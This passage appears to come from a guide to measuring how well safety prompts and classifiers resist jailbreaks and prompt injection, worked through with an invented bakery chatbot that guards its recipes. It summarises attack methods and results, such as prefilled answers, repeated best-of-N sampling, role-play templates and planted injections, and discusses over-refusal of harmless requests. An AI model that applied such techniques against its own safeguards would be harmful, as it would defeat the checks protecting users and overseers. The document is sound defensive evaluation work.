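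That is a limit on the average ASR for variants like these. The bakery may instead want to claim that few new variants from the same source would get any of the 50 recipes. Each variant then counts once, however many goals the tester tried it on, so *n* is 20. The limit is about 14%, which means that up to one new variant in seven could still get a recipe.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Highest ASR after 1,000 refusals |
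|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 33 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

A test with no successful attacks can't show which row applies, because the correlation describes how successes cluster. The best way to estimate it is usually to run the same variants with the mitigation removed, where some attacks should work. That estimate may be too low, because a good safety rule might block 19 variants completely and have no effect on the twentieth, which would cluster the successes more tightly than before. It is safer to report the limit for several correlations than to pick one.

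Very high correlations do occur. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. In a test set of 100 variants where 99 do no better than a direct request and one works as well as this opening, the average ASR would be about 1.3% and the correlation about 0.76. A tester who drew 20 of the variants at random would miss the dangerous one four times out of five.

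### Splitting a fixed budget

Trials that share a goal can be correlated too, since a chatbot may be less likely to reveal its famous lemon cake recipe than its scone recipe. Repeated trials of the same variant on the same goal are even more correlated. A tester who can afford 1,000 trials has to decide how to divide them among new variants, new goals and repeats.

A simple model helps. Differences between outcomes come from four sources: the variant, the goal, the way a particular variant suits a particular goal, and the randomness in the chatbot's answers. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be their shares, which add up to 1. If the tester tries *V* variants on each of *G* goals, *R* times each, the equivalent number of independent trials is

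1 ÷ (*a*/*V* + *b*/*G* + *c*/(*VG*) + *d*/(*VGR*)).

More repeats shrink only the last term, while more goals shrink every term except the first, which depends only on the variants. The table uses invented shares of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with 1,000 trials in every row.

| Variants | Goals | Tries of each pair | Equivalent independent trials | Highest ASR after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
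| 10 | 100 | 1 | 32 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 74 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 86 | 3.4% |

The best split between variants, goals and attempts depends on how much each contributes to the variation in results, but using too few variants is usually the most serious mistake. If variants account for 30% of that variation, 20 variants can never give more information than about 67 independent trials (20 ÷ 0.3), even with a million goals.

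The tester also doesn't have to try every variant on every goal. With 1,000 different variants, each tried once on one of 50 goals, the same formula gives about 345 equivalent trials and a limit of 0.9%. This works only if the variants really differ. Writing good variants takes much longer than sending them, so a realistic plan might be to write as many as the bakery has time for and then spread the remaining trials over the goals.

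The right numbers also depend on what the test is meant to show. If the bakery adds new recipes every week and wants to know whether its rule will protect them, it should test many goals. If it is worried about a customer who sends the same message all evening, it should repeat each attempt, even though repeats add the least to the precision of an average.

Repeating an attempt is useful only if the chatbot's answers can differ. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same text 100 times to a model set to always give its most likely answer. This was in effect a single attempt, and they reran the whole experiment after noticing. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each goal by the number of attempts. In their corrected runs, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio is a warning but doesn't prove a mistake, because a filter that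 blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An average attack success rate (ASR) of 1% can mean that every attack has a 1% chance of working, or that 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do. A test that tries each attack once gives an ASR of about 1% in both cases.

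| How the 1% arises | Same attack 100 times | A new random attack each time |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| 1% of attacks always work, the rest never | 1% | 63% |

Repeating a single attack helps an attacker only if the outcome depends partly on chance. Switching attacks works well in both cases, which is another reason for the tester to use trials on variants. Real systems fall somewhere between the two rows, and the tester can't tell where from an ASR based on single attempts.

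Zhang and colleagues found two safeguards near opposite ends of this range. They protected Gemma-2-9B with SAGE, the instruction to judge each request before answering, and separately with the classifier Llama Guard 3. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier 95.6%, so over 20 times as many attempts got past the classifier. But after 100 attempts on each of 100 goals, at least one attempt had succeeded on 12 goals with SAGE and on 10 with the classifier.

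If every goal had been equally at risk on every attempt, SAGE would have failed on about 18 goals and the classifier on 99. The classifier's failures must therefore have been concentrated in a few goals. This is expected, because a classifier with fixed settings always gives the same verdict on the same text. With SAGE, the main model generates a new verdict each time, so an attacker who keeps trying may get one that lets the request through. The bakery's no-recipe rule also depends on the model's randomly varying answers. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to matter more for a safety prompt than for a classifier.

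Aljumaily and colleagues found that their most successful type of injection worked about half the time. They calculated that an attacker who wrote ten different messages of that type would succeed 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one who sent the same message ten times. Resending is also very likely to work because single attempts succeed so often.

A tester who wants to know the risk from repeated attempts should measure it for each goal and then average. Suppose a variant gets the lemon cake recipe in 2 of 20 tries, an invented result. The chance that five tries picked at random from those 20 include a success is

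If 18 of 20 attempts fail, the chance that 5 attempts drawn at random from those 20 include at least one success is 1 − (ways to choose 5 of the 18 failures) ÷ (ways to choose 5 of all 20) = 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 45%.

The tester repeats this for the other goals and averages the results. Using the overall ASR in the formula for independent attempts would overstate the risk, as it does for Llama Guard. With only 20 tries, the exact method can't directly estimate the risk from a customer who makes 200.

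Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as leaks, and its errors are independent, it will report a leak for 63% of goals after 100 tries each on a chatbot that never leaked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the success rate of sending unchanged harmful requests several times. The rate was 100% according to a check that looked only for typical refusal phrases, 50% according to a language model that assessed the answers, and 42% in the researchers' own informal review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

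### Gray Swan's single-attempt rates

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt. The tests cover requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, in both single messages and longer conversations. The first column below shows the tracker's results for two models from November 2026. The other two columns show what would happen if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

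| Model and subject | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

The last two columns are upper limits for someone who keeps repeating one attack. If each attack either always or never works on a given request, 100 attempts succeed no more often than one. The chance of getting chemical help from GPT-6.2 Astra with 100 attempts of the same attack could therefore be anywhere between 1.4% and 76%.

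Repeated attempts could also change the order of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lower rate in both subjects, but it would be easier to break by repetition if its failures were random and Gemini 4 Neon's were fixed. The published rates are good evidence about single attempts but weak evidence about a persistent attacker.

Results from Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggest that chance plays a limited part in whether an attacker succeeds. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Participants sent over 1,200 messages on average, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any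 model.

This is surely partly because many people sent a few messages and left. But the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, which is consistent with some people finding an attack that works and using it repeatedly. For a tester, 133 breaks made that way are much closer to one discovery than to 133 separate ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A bakery whose chatbot answers a million messages a year can't test a million in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show how to estimate the risk from a much smaller sample. They measured each message's probability of getting a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it got one. Many messages that look safe have a small chance of failure, and a tester can use those chances to estimate the risk from worse messages that aren't in the sample.

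The tester measures this probability for every message in the sample, takes the ten highest, and converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, implies that for many distributions the top scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the sample size. The tester then fits that line and extends it to larger samples.

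An invented example with two points instead of ten shows the arithmetic. In a sample of 1,000 messages, the riskiest one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a recipe, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91 between the two points, a factor of 0.75. Extending the line assumes that −ln *p* falls by the same factor with each further tenfold step, to one in 10,000 and beyond.

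| Riskiest message in | −ln *p* | Chance of getting a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |

The bakery can also combine the forecasts to estimate the chance that at least one customer gets a recipe. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high even if no single message is particularly dangerous, because many small chances add up.

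They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

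The average error was still a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been off by factors in the thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and even large relative errors changed them by less than two percentage points on average. The method is more useful to a developer for judging whether a risk is negligible or worrying than for estimating an exact rate.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's word probabilities. A black-box tester often can't see those probabilities and has to send each message many times instead. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting 100 to 500 answers per request. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. At 100 tries each, the bakery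 would need 100,000 calls to test a sample of 1,000 messages. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on messages that are clearly not among the riskiest.

The forecasts can fail if future messages come from a different source than the sample or if attackers adapt. The line depends on ten messages, and another sample might contain quite different ones. A small sample may also not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. If hardly any message in the sample gets a harmful answer, the tester can't fit a line and has to use three divided by *n* instead.

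Researchers have also forecast how many goals an attacker will reach by trying each one repeatedly. The 2024 paper that introduced the best-of-N attack reported that success grew as a power law with the number of attempts. Researchers could extend this curve to predict success with more attempts, but its slope differed between combinations of attack, model and judge, and nobody knew it in advance.

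Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, traced the slope to differences between goals. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. A number *α* describes how many goals have chances close to zero. From the results of *n* attempts per goal, the forecast for a larger number *N* is

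share of goals still safe after *N* = share still safe after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the bakery's secrets are still safe after 100 attempts each and *α* is 0.4. About 16% (40% × 0.1^0.4) should still be safe after 1,000 attempts each.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two models and two judges, their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request will never succeed if the first 100 attempts all failed. For random letter noise against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the actual success rate after 1,000 attempts was 93% by one judge's scoring, compared with 89% predicted by Feng and colleagues' method and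 77% by the simpler one.

The forecast also remained fairly accurate with fewer goals. Its average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 goals to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. This makes it practical for a developer who wants to estimate what a persistent attacker could do, as long as the attempts are independent and the goals are typical.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his experiments on small open models, the slope kept getting steeper, from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. He replaced the beta distribution with a model from physics, in which each request has to get over a barrier of random height. When fitted to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, the model predicted the share of requests still safe after up to 10,000 versions with an average error of about 23%. Feng and colleagues' method was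 off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the method doesn't yet reduce the number of answers a tester has to sample. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, so he used 30,000 answers per request to predict the result of 10,000. Most of his attacks also added noise inside the model, which a black-box tester can't do. People who checked a sample of the answers his main judge had marked unsafe found only 14% of them harmful, so the rates themselves are unreliable.

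Biroli also shows how a small set of goals can distort a forecast. Once attackers have reached every goal but the hardest, the rest of the curve depends on that one goal, and the share of goals still safe begins to fall much faster. This drop came later when Biroli included more goals, which suggests that it was a property of the test set and not of the models, as some researchers had thought. If the bakery tests ten secrets and the last one leaks after 200 attempts, the curve reaches zero there, even though an eleventh secret might have taken thousands of attempts to leak.

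## Comparing the system with and without the mitigation

A chatbot that resists most attacks with its safety prompt might resist just as many without it. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six jailbreaks on several small open models, with and without two sentences telling the model that it is a safe, harmless assistant and should refuse harmful requests. Adding those sentences cut the attack success rate from 13.5% to 4.5% on Llama 2, and from 48.0% to 9.2% on Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The reduction was much larger on Qwen (nearly 39 percentage points, compared with 9 on Llama 2), although someone who saw only the rates with the prompt might conclude that it works better on Llama 2.

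A low score is even harder to interpret with newer models, because they refuse many old attacks without any added defence. When Luo and Han tested GPT-5.4-mini with no defence in place, one type of attack got harmful answers to only 2% of requests. Against that attack, even an irrelevant system prompt would have looked at least as good as most published defences.

### Four attack success rates

The bakery therefore needs to measure its attack success rate (ASR) with and without the no-recipe rule on both the development set and the held-out set. Within each set, only the rule changes, while the variants, goals, settings and judge stay the same. The numbers here are invented.

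| Attacks | ASR without the rule | ASR with the rule | Mitigation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Held-out set | 35% | 21% | 14 points |

The mitigation effect is the ASR without the mitigation minus the ASR with it. The retained effect is the held-out effect divided by the development effect:

14 ÷ 38 ≈ 37%.

A little over a third of the protection carried over to attacks the rule's author hadn't seen. A reader would think the rule nearly perfect from the 2% alone, and couldn't tell from the 21% alone whether it helped at all.

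The retained effect can mislead when the two sets of attacks differ in strength. If the held-out attacks had succeeded only 10% of the time without the rule, the rule could have blocked them all and still had a retained effect of just 26% (10 ÷ 38). It helps to look also at the share of successes that the rule removed, which in the table is 95% on the development set and 40% on the held-out set. The simplest solution is to publish all four success rates, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they prefer.

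### Keeping everything else the same

If the tester runs every attack without the rule on Monday and with it on Thursday, any change the provider makes on Wednesday will look like an effect of the rule. Interleaving the runs is safer. For each pair of a variant and a goal, the tester sends the attack with and without the rule, in random order and within a few moments of each other.

Each attempt also needs a fresh conversation, because an early refusal may make the model more likely to refuse later attacks in the same chat. In *The Violation State* (2026), ChatGPT refused a request to remove an image's watermark at the start of 30 sessions, then refused 116 of the 120 prompts that followed. It refused none of the same prompts in ten sessions without the image.

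Adding any text to a prompt can change how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues added three everyday questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, to a safety prompt. Across five models, the change in the share of safe responses under attack ranged from −21.2 to +4.7 points. So the bakery should also test a placebo, a neutral passage of the same length as the rule and in the same position.

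Suppose the held-out ASR is 35% with nothing added, 29% with the placebo and 21% with the rule (invented numbers). The rule still lowers the bakery's ASR by 14 points, but the placebo, a paragraph about parking, lowers it by 6. Only the remaining 8 points depend on the rule's content.

Wang and colleagues' everyday examples can serve as a placebo for their refusal examples. On Llama 2, adding three sample refusals to the safety prompt changed the safe rate by 0.1 points, while adding everyday examples lowered it by 9.7 points. The content of the refusals therefore raised the safe rate by nearly 10 points compared with other examples, an effect that a comparison with the safety prompt alone would miss. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the refusals did about 15 points worse than the everyday examples.

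Writing a good placebo takes some care. Researchers in neighbouring fields have tried several kinds:

- *Latent Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can detect changes to their internal states, compares an informative document with meaningless filler and with a cheerful text about gardening, both of similar length.
- *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, keeps a prompt's layout and replaces only the informative block.
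- *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which studies refusals in long contexts, warns that padding related to fraud or hate speech could itself make a model refuse more.

For the bakery, a suitable placebo might be firm instructions about how to describe delivery times, with no mention of secrets, safety or refusing.

### Harmless requests in both arms

A chatbot that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that avoids rewarding this by scoring each model both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones about the same type of harm. The bakery can similarly send its chatbot harmless requests with and without the rule and compare the benign refusal rates.

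Which harmless requests it sends matters a great deal. *Beyond the Prompt* reports that the self-reminder and the optimised suffix RPO led to refusals on under 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous, the self-reminder raised the refusal rate by 8.34 points and RPO by 16.11, from 12.22% without a defence. (The experiments used diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order, so the figures may differ for ordinary chatbots.)

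The bakery would therefore learn very little from questions about opening hours. It should ask the chatbot how long the lemon cake keeps, whether it contains nuts, and how to make a different lemon cake at home. A rule that stops the chatbot from answering the question about nuts could do more harm than a leaked recipe.

Comparing the system with and without a safeguard also keeps testers from blaming the wrong one. Luo and Han combined several classifiers with a self-reminder on GPT-5.4-mini, and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 0% to 7.6%. The rate was 8.0% with a similar combination that left out the reminder, so the reminder probably didn't cause the increase.

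### How precise is the 14-point effect?

Suppose the bakery's held-out results come from 400 pairs of a variant and a goal, with one attempt per arm. These invented counts match the earlier percentages:

| | Leak with the rule | Refusal with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak without the rule** | 70 | 70 |
| **Refusal without the rule** | 14 | 246 |

Without the rule, 140 attempts (35%) leaked, compared with 84 (21%) with it. The rule blocked 70 attempts that had leaked without it, but another 14 leaked only with the rule. The other 316 pairs had the same outcome both times, so they provide no evidence about the direction of the effect.

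If *b* is the number newly blocked, *c* the number newly successful and *n* the number of pairs, the effect is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* and its approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n* = 1.96 × √(84 − 7.84) ÷ 400 ≈ 4.3 points.

The effect is therefore 14 points, plus or minus about 4. If the tester analyzed the two arms as separate samples rather than as pairs, the margin would be about 6 points, and reducing it to 4 would take roughly twice as many attempts.

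The 14 new successes may be due to chance rather than the rule, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt each time. The tester can check by running the arm without the rule twice. If about 14 pairs switch from refusal to leak between those runs, chance is enough to explain the new successes.

This margin still assumes that the 400 pairs are independent, but pairs that share a variant usually aren't. Suppose the pairs come from 20 variants, each tried on 20 goals. The rule might newly block 14 attacks on each of four variants and make no net difference on the other 16. The totals would still be 70 and 14, but the evidence for the rule would come from only four variants.

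To allow for this, the tester can resample by variant:

1. Draw 20 variants at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 20 pairs for each variant drawn, and recalculate the effect.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In this example, the range is about 3.5 to 28 points, so the rule probably helps. But even if the 38 points on the development set were exact, the retained effect could be anywhere from 9% to 74%. To include the uncertainty in the 38 points too, the tester would resample both sets each time and recalculate the ratio.

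### Effects that depend on the attack and the model

A mitigation's effect can realistically be concentrated in a few attacks. Luo and Han gave each attack the same number of tries with and without the defence, but the average reductions in attack success they reported for prompt-level mitigations still hide large differences between attacks. These are their results for the self-reminder on GPT-3.5, counting an attack on a request as successful if any try worked.

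| Type of attack | Without the reminder | With it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimised on other models | 94% | 3% | 91 points |
| Instructions that rule out refusal phrases | 92% | 69% | 23 points |
| Template with an optimised suffix | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| Request rewritten and disguised by a language model | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

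Nobody tuned the reminder on these attacks, so this isn't a held-out test. If a developer had used the first type as its development set and held out the fourth, the retained effect would have been about 2%. Repeated tries account for some of the weak results. When Luo and Han counted only one pass through each attack's variants, the effects were 85, 26, 12, 9 and 6 points, so the reminder was slightly more effective against attackers who give up early.

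The effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Against the template with an optimised suffix, the self-reminder alone left GPT-3.5's failure rate at 96%, and refusal examples alone left it at 99%. When Luo and Han applied the examples first and then the reminder, the rate fell to 22%, but the reverse order gave 78%. The bakery should therefore test its rule inside the full system prompt it plans to use, and test again if it rearranges that prompt.

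Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied prompt injection in systems where a language model reports the verdict of a logic program. An attacker planted text in the material the model read to make it report the opposite verdict. Huang and Deng tested the same logic problems with and without a hardened system prompt, which told the model to distrust that material and treat the program's verdict as authoritative. They ran 96 trials per model in each condition.

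| Model | ASR without hardening | ASR with hardening | Effect | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% | 67 points | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% | 30 points | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% | 47 points | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% | 27 points | 96% |

With the hardening prompt, gpt-oss and Llama seem to fail about equally often, but the prompt reduced failures by more than twice as much for gpt-oss. Qwen's failure rate fell by the fewest percentage points but by the largest proportion, because it had the fewest failures without the prompt. A company that tests a safety prompt on one model and then switches to a cheaper one has to test the prompt again on the new model.

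Overall, the hardening lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 61% to 14%, an effect of 47 points. Against a new attack written to cancel the hardening, it lowered the ASR only from 64% to 43%. That is 21 points, a retained effect of 45%. The starting rates were nearly the same, so the weaker result can't be due to a lack of successful attacks to block.

### Held-out attacks that never worked

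Some held-out attacks fail even without the mitigation, so it has nothing to block. Luo and Han tried three well-known persona attacks on GPT-4o, five times per request, and none succeeded, while 7% of plain requests with no attack did. If the bakery's chatbot ran on a similar model and the held-out family consisted of old personas, the test would find no leaks with or without the rule. A report that left out the result without the rule could make this look like perfect protection against an unseen family.

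Mixing such attacks into a larger set has the opposite effect. If the bakery added 400 pairs to its 400 held-out pairs, and the new ones never leaked in either arm, the mitigation effect would halve from 14 points to 7 and the retained effect would fall from 37% to 18%, even though the rule worked as well as before.

The tester should report how many variants ever worked without the rule, and give their results separately. But one failure doesn't show that a variant is useless, since *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe answers to requests that the model refused at first. A variant might also work only when the rule is present, for example if it quotes the rule and includes arguments against it.

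When almost every attack fails even without the rule, the rule has few successful attacks to prevent, so its effect is hard to measure. Luo and Han's pilot attacks had success rates near zero on the strongest commercial models, and they measured their main results on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because attacks on those models succeed more often. The effect is easier to measure on such models, but the result is less relevant to the model the bakery uses. If the bakery has the time, it is better to keep testing its own model and either find stronger attacks or try each pair more often.

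### Attacks chosen because they worked once

Filtering out useless attacks by running each one once without the mitigation and keeping those that succeed can greatly exaggerate the mitigation's effect. As with attacks generated on the target, some of those successes will be luck. Suppose every attack has a 30% chance of working on each attempt (an invented figure), and 120 of 400 attacks succeed without the rule. The tester then runs those 120 with the rule, and 36 succeed. The ASR seems to have fallen from 100% to 30%, but a rule that does nothing would have produced the same result, because these attacks work 30% of the time anyway.

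In general, if each attack has its own chance *p* of succeeding, the attacks that worked once will work again at an average rate of

average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*.

If a tester reruns only the attacks that succeeded once without the rule, some will fail by chance even if the rule has no effect. If half of all the attacks tried have a 50% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, on average only 0.13 ÷ 0.30, or about 43%, of the rerun attacks will succeed again. A tester who didn't know this would credit the rule with the 57-point drop.

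A milder form of the problem appears in a study of prompt injection by Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), which used *pikit*, a toolkit from the Chinese company Tencent. The toolkit combines 13 ways of wording an injection with 16 kinds of carrier, such as emails and web pages, each as plain text or as a file. Ying and colleagues tested nine prompt-level defences on a coding agent. They used only a "high-risk subset" of the nine combinations that had succeeded most often in screening, each with 35 malicious instructions, which gave 315 attacks per defence. They compared each defended run with a run of the same attack without a defence. Across all nine defences, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 6.00% to 1.69%.

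The matching is good practice, but Ying and colleagues report no fresh undefended runs after choosing the subset. If the baseline comes from the screening, some of the fall is due to chance, because combinations chosen partly for lucky results would tend to do worse in a second run even without a defence. There are 416 possible combinations (13 × 16 × 2). Suppose that each worked 1% of the time (an invented figure) and was tried 35 times in the screening. The nine luckiest would have about 20 successes in 315 attempts, or 6%, which is almost exactly the reported baseline. If those nine were run another 315 times without any defence, they would have about three successes.

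Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. The two weakest defences, which restate the task after the untrusted text or enclose that text in random characters, still let through 10 attacks each, too many for a true rate of 1%. But if those two had no effect, the subset's rate without any defence would be about 3.2%, and the average effect of the nine defences would fall from 4.3 points to 1.5.

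The differences between the defences are more trustworthy, because all nine faced the same selected attacks. The two best, a warning with worked examples and a statement of which instructions take priority, let through only one attack each. But all the comparisons still depend on the same 19 or so attacks that succeeded in the baseline, so the 2,832 completed pairs across the nine defences make the evidence look much larger than it is.

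The remedy is again a fresh run without the defence. Luo and Han also reused their selection runs as the baseline, but this matters less. They chose whole attack methods based on results from 100 requests and six models, with at least five tries per request, so luck had much less influence on the choice.

### Refusals triggered by the attack's format

A safety prompt may also block attacks for the wrong reason. If the bakery's rule makes the chatbot refuse all role-play, it will stop role-play attacks without detecting that they ask for a recipe. The chatbot will also refuse a parent who wants a bedtime story about a baker, and the rule may do nothing against attacks in other formats.

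*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes part of this to safety training. Models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learn to associate refusing with harmless features of those requests as well as harmful ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured something similar in a detector meant to respond to harm, based on a model's internal states. The detector also reacted to 78% of harmless, slightly edgy requests placed inside a jailbreak template. After further training on harmless requests in that template, it reacted to none of them and still caught every harmful one.

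A black-box tester can run the same kind of check by putting harmless goals into the attack variants. The bakery might insert a question about opening hours into each role-play script and send it with and without the rule. If the chatbot refuses 5% of these without the rule and 60% with it (invented numbers), much of the rule's success against role-play probably comes from refusing the role-play format, whether or not the request is harmful.

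The harm from refusing every request in a format depends on how many people use that format innocently. Hardly anyone asks about opening hours in cipher, so a bakery chatbot that refuses all ciphers would block few legitimate questions. Refusing all role-play would do more harm, because many people use it innocently. In both cases the bakery should expect a lower retained effect on new attack families, since a new family usually uses a new format.

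### The MLCommons benchmark and its negative gaps

Refusals of this kind may explain some odd results in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026. The benchmark compares the same model with and without an attack, so it measures the effect of jailbreaks rather than the effect of a mitigation.

MLCommons chose 264 attacker goals, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that had produced an unsafe response from at least two models but that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked short, clear requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks. Because the prompts were selected partly by how models had responded to them, using the screening results as the "before" result would have been a mistake. MLCommons avoided this by measuring its baseline in new runs.

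MLCommons then tested eight models with downloadable weights. Each model received the goals as plain requests and again as jailbreaks, always in a single message and with the same settings. The jailbreaks came from published research, practitioners and the community. The results include 11 of the 12, because MLCommons's automated judge couldn't properly score the responses to the other one.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

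Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

The overall rise in unsafe responses, from 11.08% to 18.65%, is therefore an average gap of 7.57 points. The judge made many errors in calibration, so the two rates are less reliable than comparisons between them.

The gap was largest where models were safest to begin with. For violent crime, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. MLCommons suggests this is because attacks have the most refusals to overcome on requests that models nearly always refuse. The starting figures come from small samples, though. With 24 goals and eight models, 1.56% is just three responses. Role-play and templates were the most effective attacks, producing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, followed by attacks that ask for output in a structured format, at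 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each produced unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests.

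MLCommons offers several possible causes and says that its results can't distinguish between them:

- The model may have failed to understand the altered request, and so given a useless but harmless answer.
- The judge may have failed to decode a harmful answer that the model wrote in cipher or some other unusual form.
- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form, whatever the request inside.
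- The model may really resist these attacks.

Chance could also produce a small negative gap, since each model's baseline comes from 264 responses and has a margin of error of about 4 points. More tests could distinguish between some of these explanations. If a model also refuses harmless requests in the same jailbreaks, it is probably reacting to their form. If it tries to answer but responds to the wrong request, it has misinterpreted the prompt. MLCommons says it may separately test for refusals caused by a jailbreak's form in future.

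To measure a mitigation, the tester has to compare the attack results with and without it, and can report the results for plain requests alongside them. The Resilience Gap can't replace this comparison, because it can grow when a safety prompt works. Suppose plain requests get a recipe 20% of the time without the bakery's rule, and attacks 35% of the time (all figures here are invented). With the rule, those rates fall to 2% and 21%. The rule helps in both cases, yet the gap rises from 15 points to 19 because the rule lowers the success rate of plain requests more than that of attacks.

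### What an API hides

All these comparisons assume that removing the rule changes nothing else in the system, and that the tester knows what else the system contains. Both assumptions are hard to verify through an API.

The service may have other filters. If a classifier rejects an attack before the model reads it, the bakery's rule can't affect the result, which is a refusal with or without the rule. The comparison then shows what the rule adds to the filters, which is what the bakery needs to know, but not how well the rule would work alone. Filters can also distort comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can run an open model without filters, but the scores reflect any filters as well as the models.

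The provider may also add its own text, as xAI did when its API put a fixed safety prompt before every conversation. The arm "without the mitigation" then already includes a safety prompt. The bakery's rule may look weak because it repeats instructions in the hidden prompt, and it may matter more if the provider removes that prompt.

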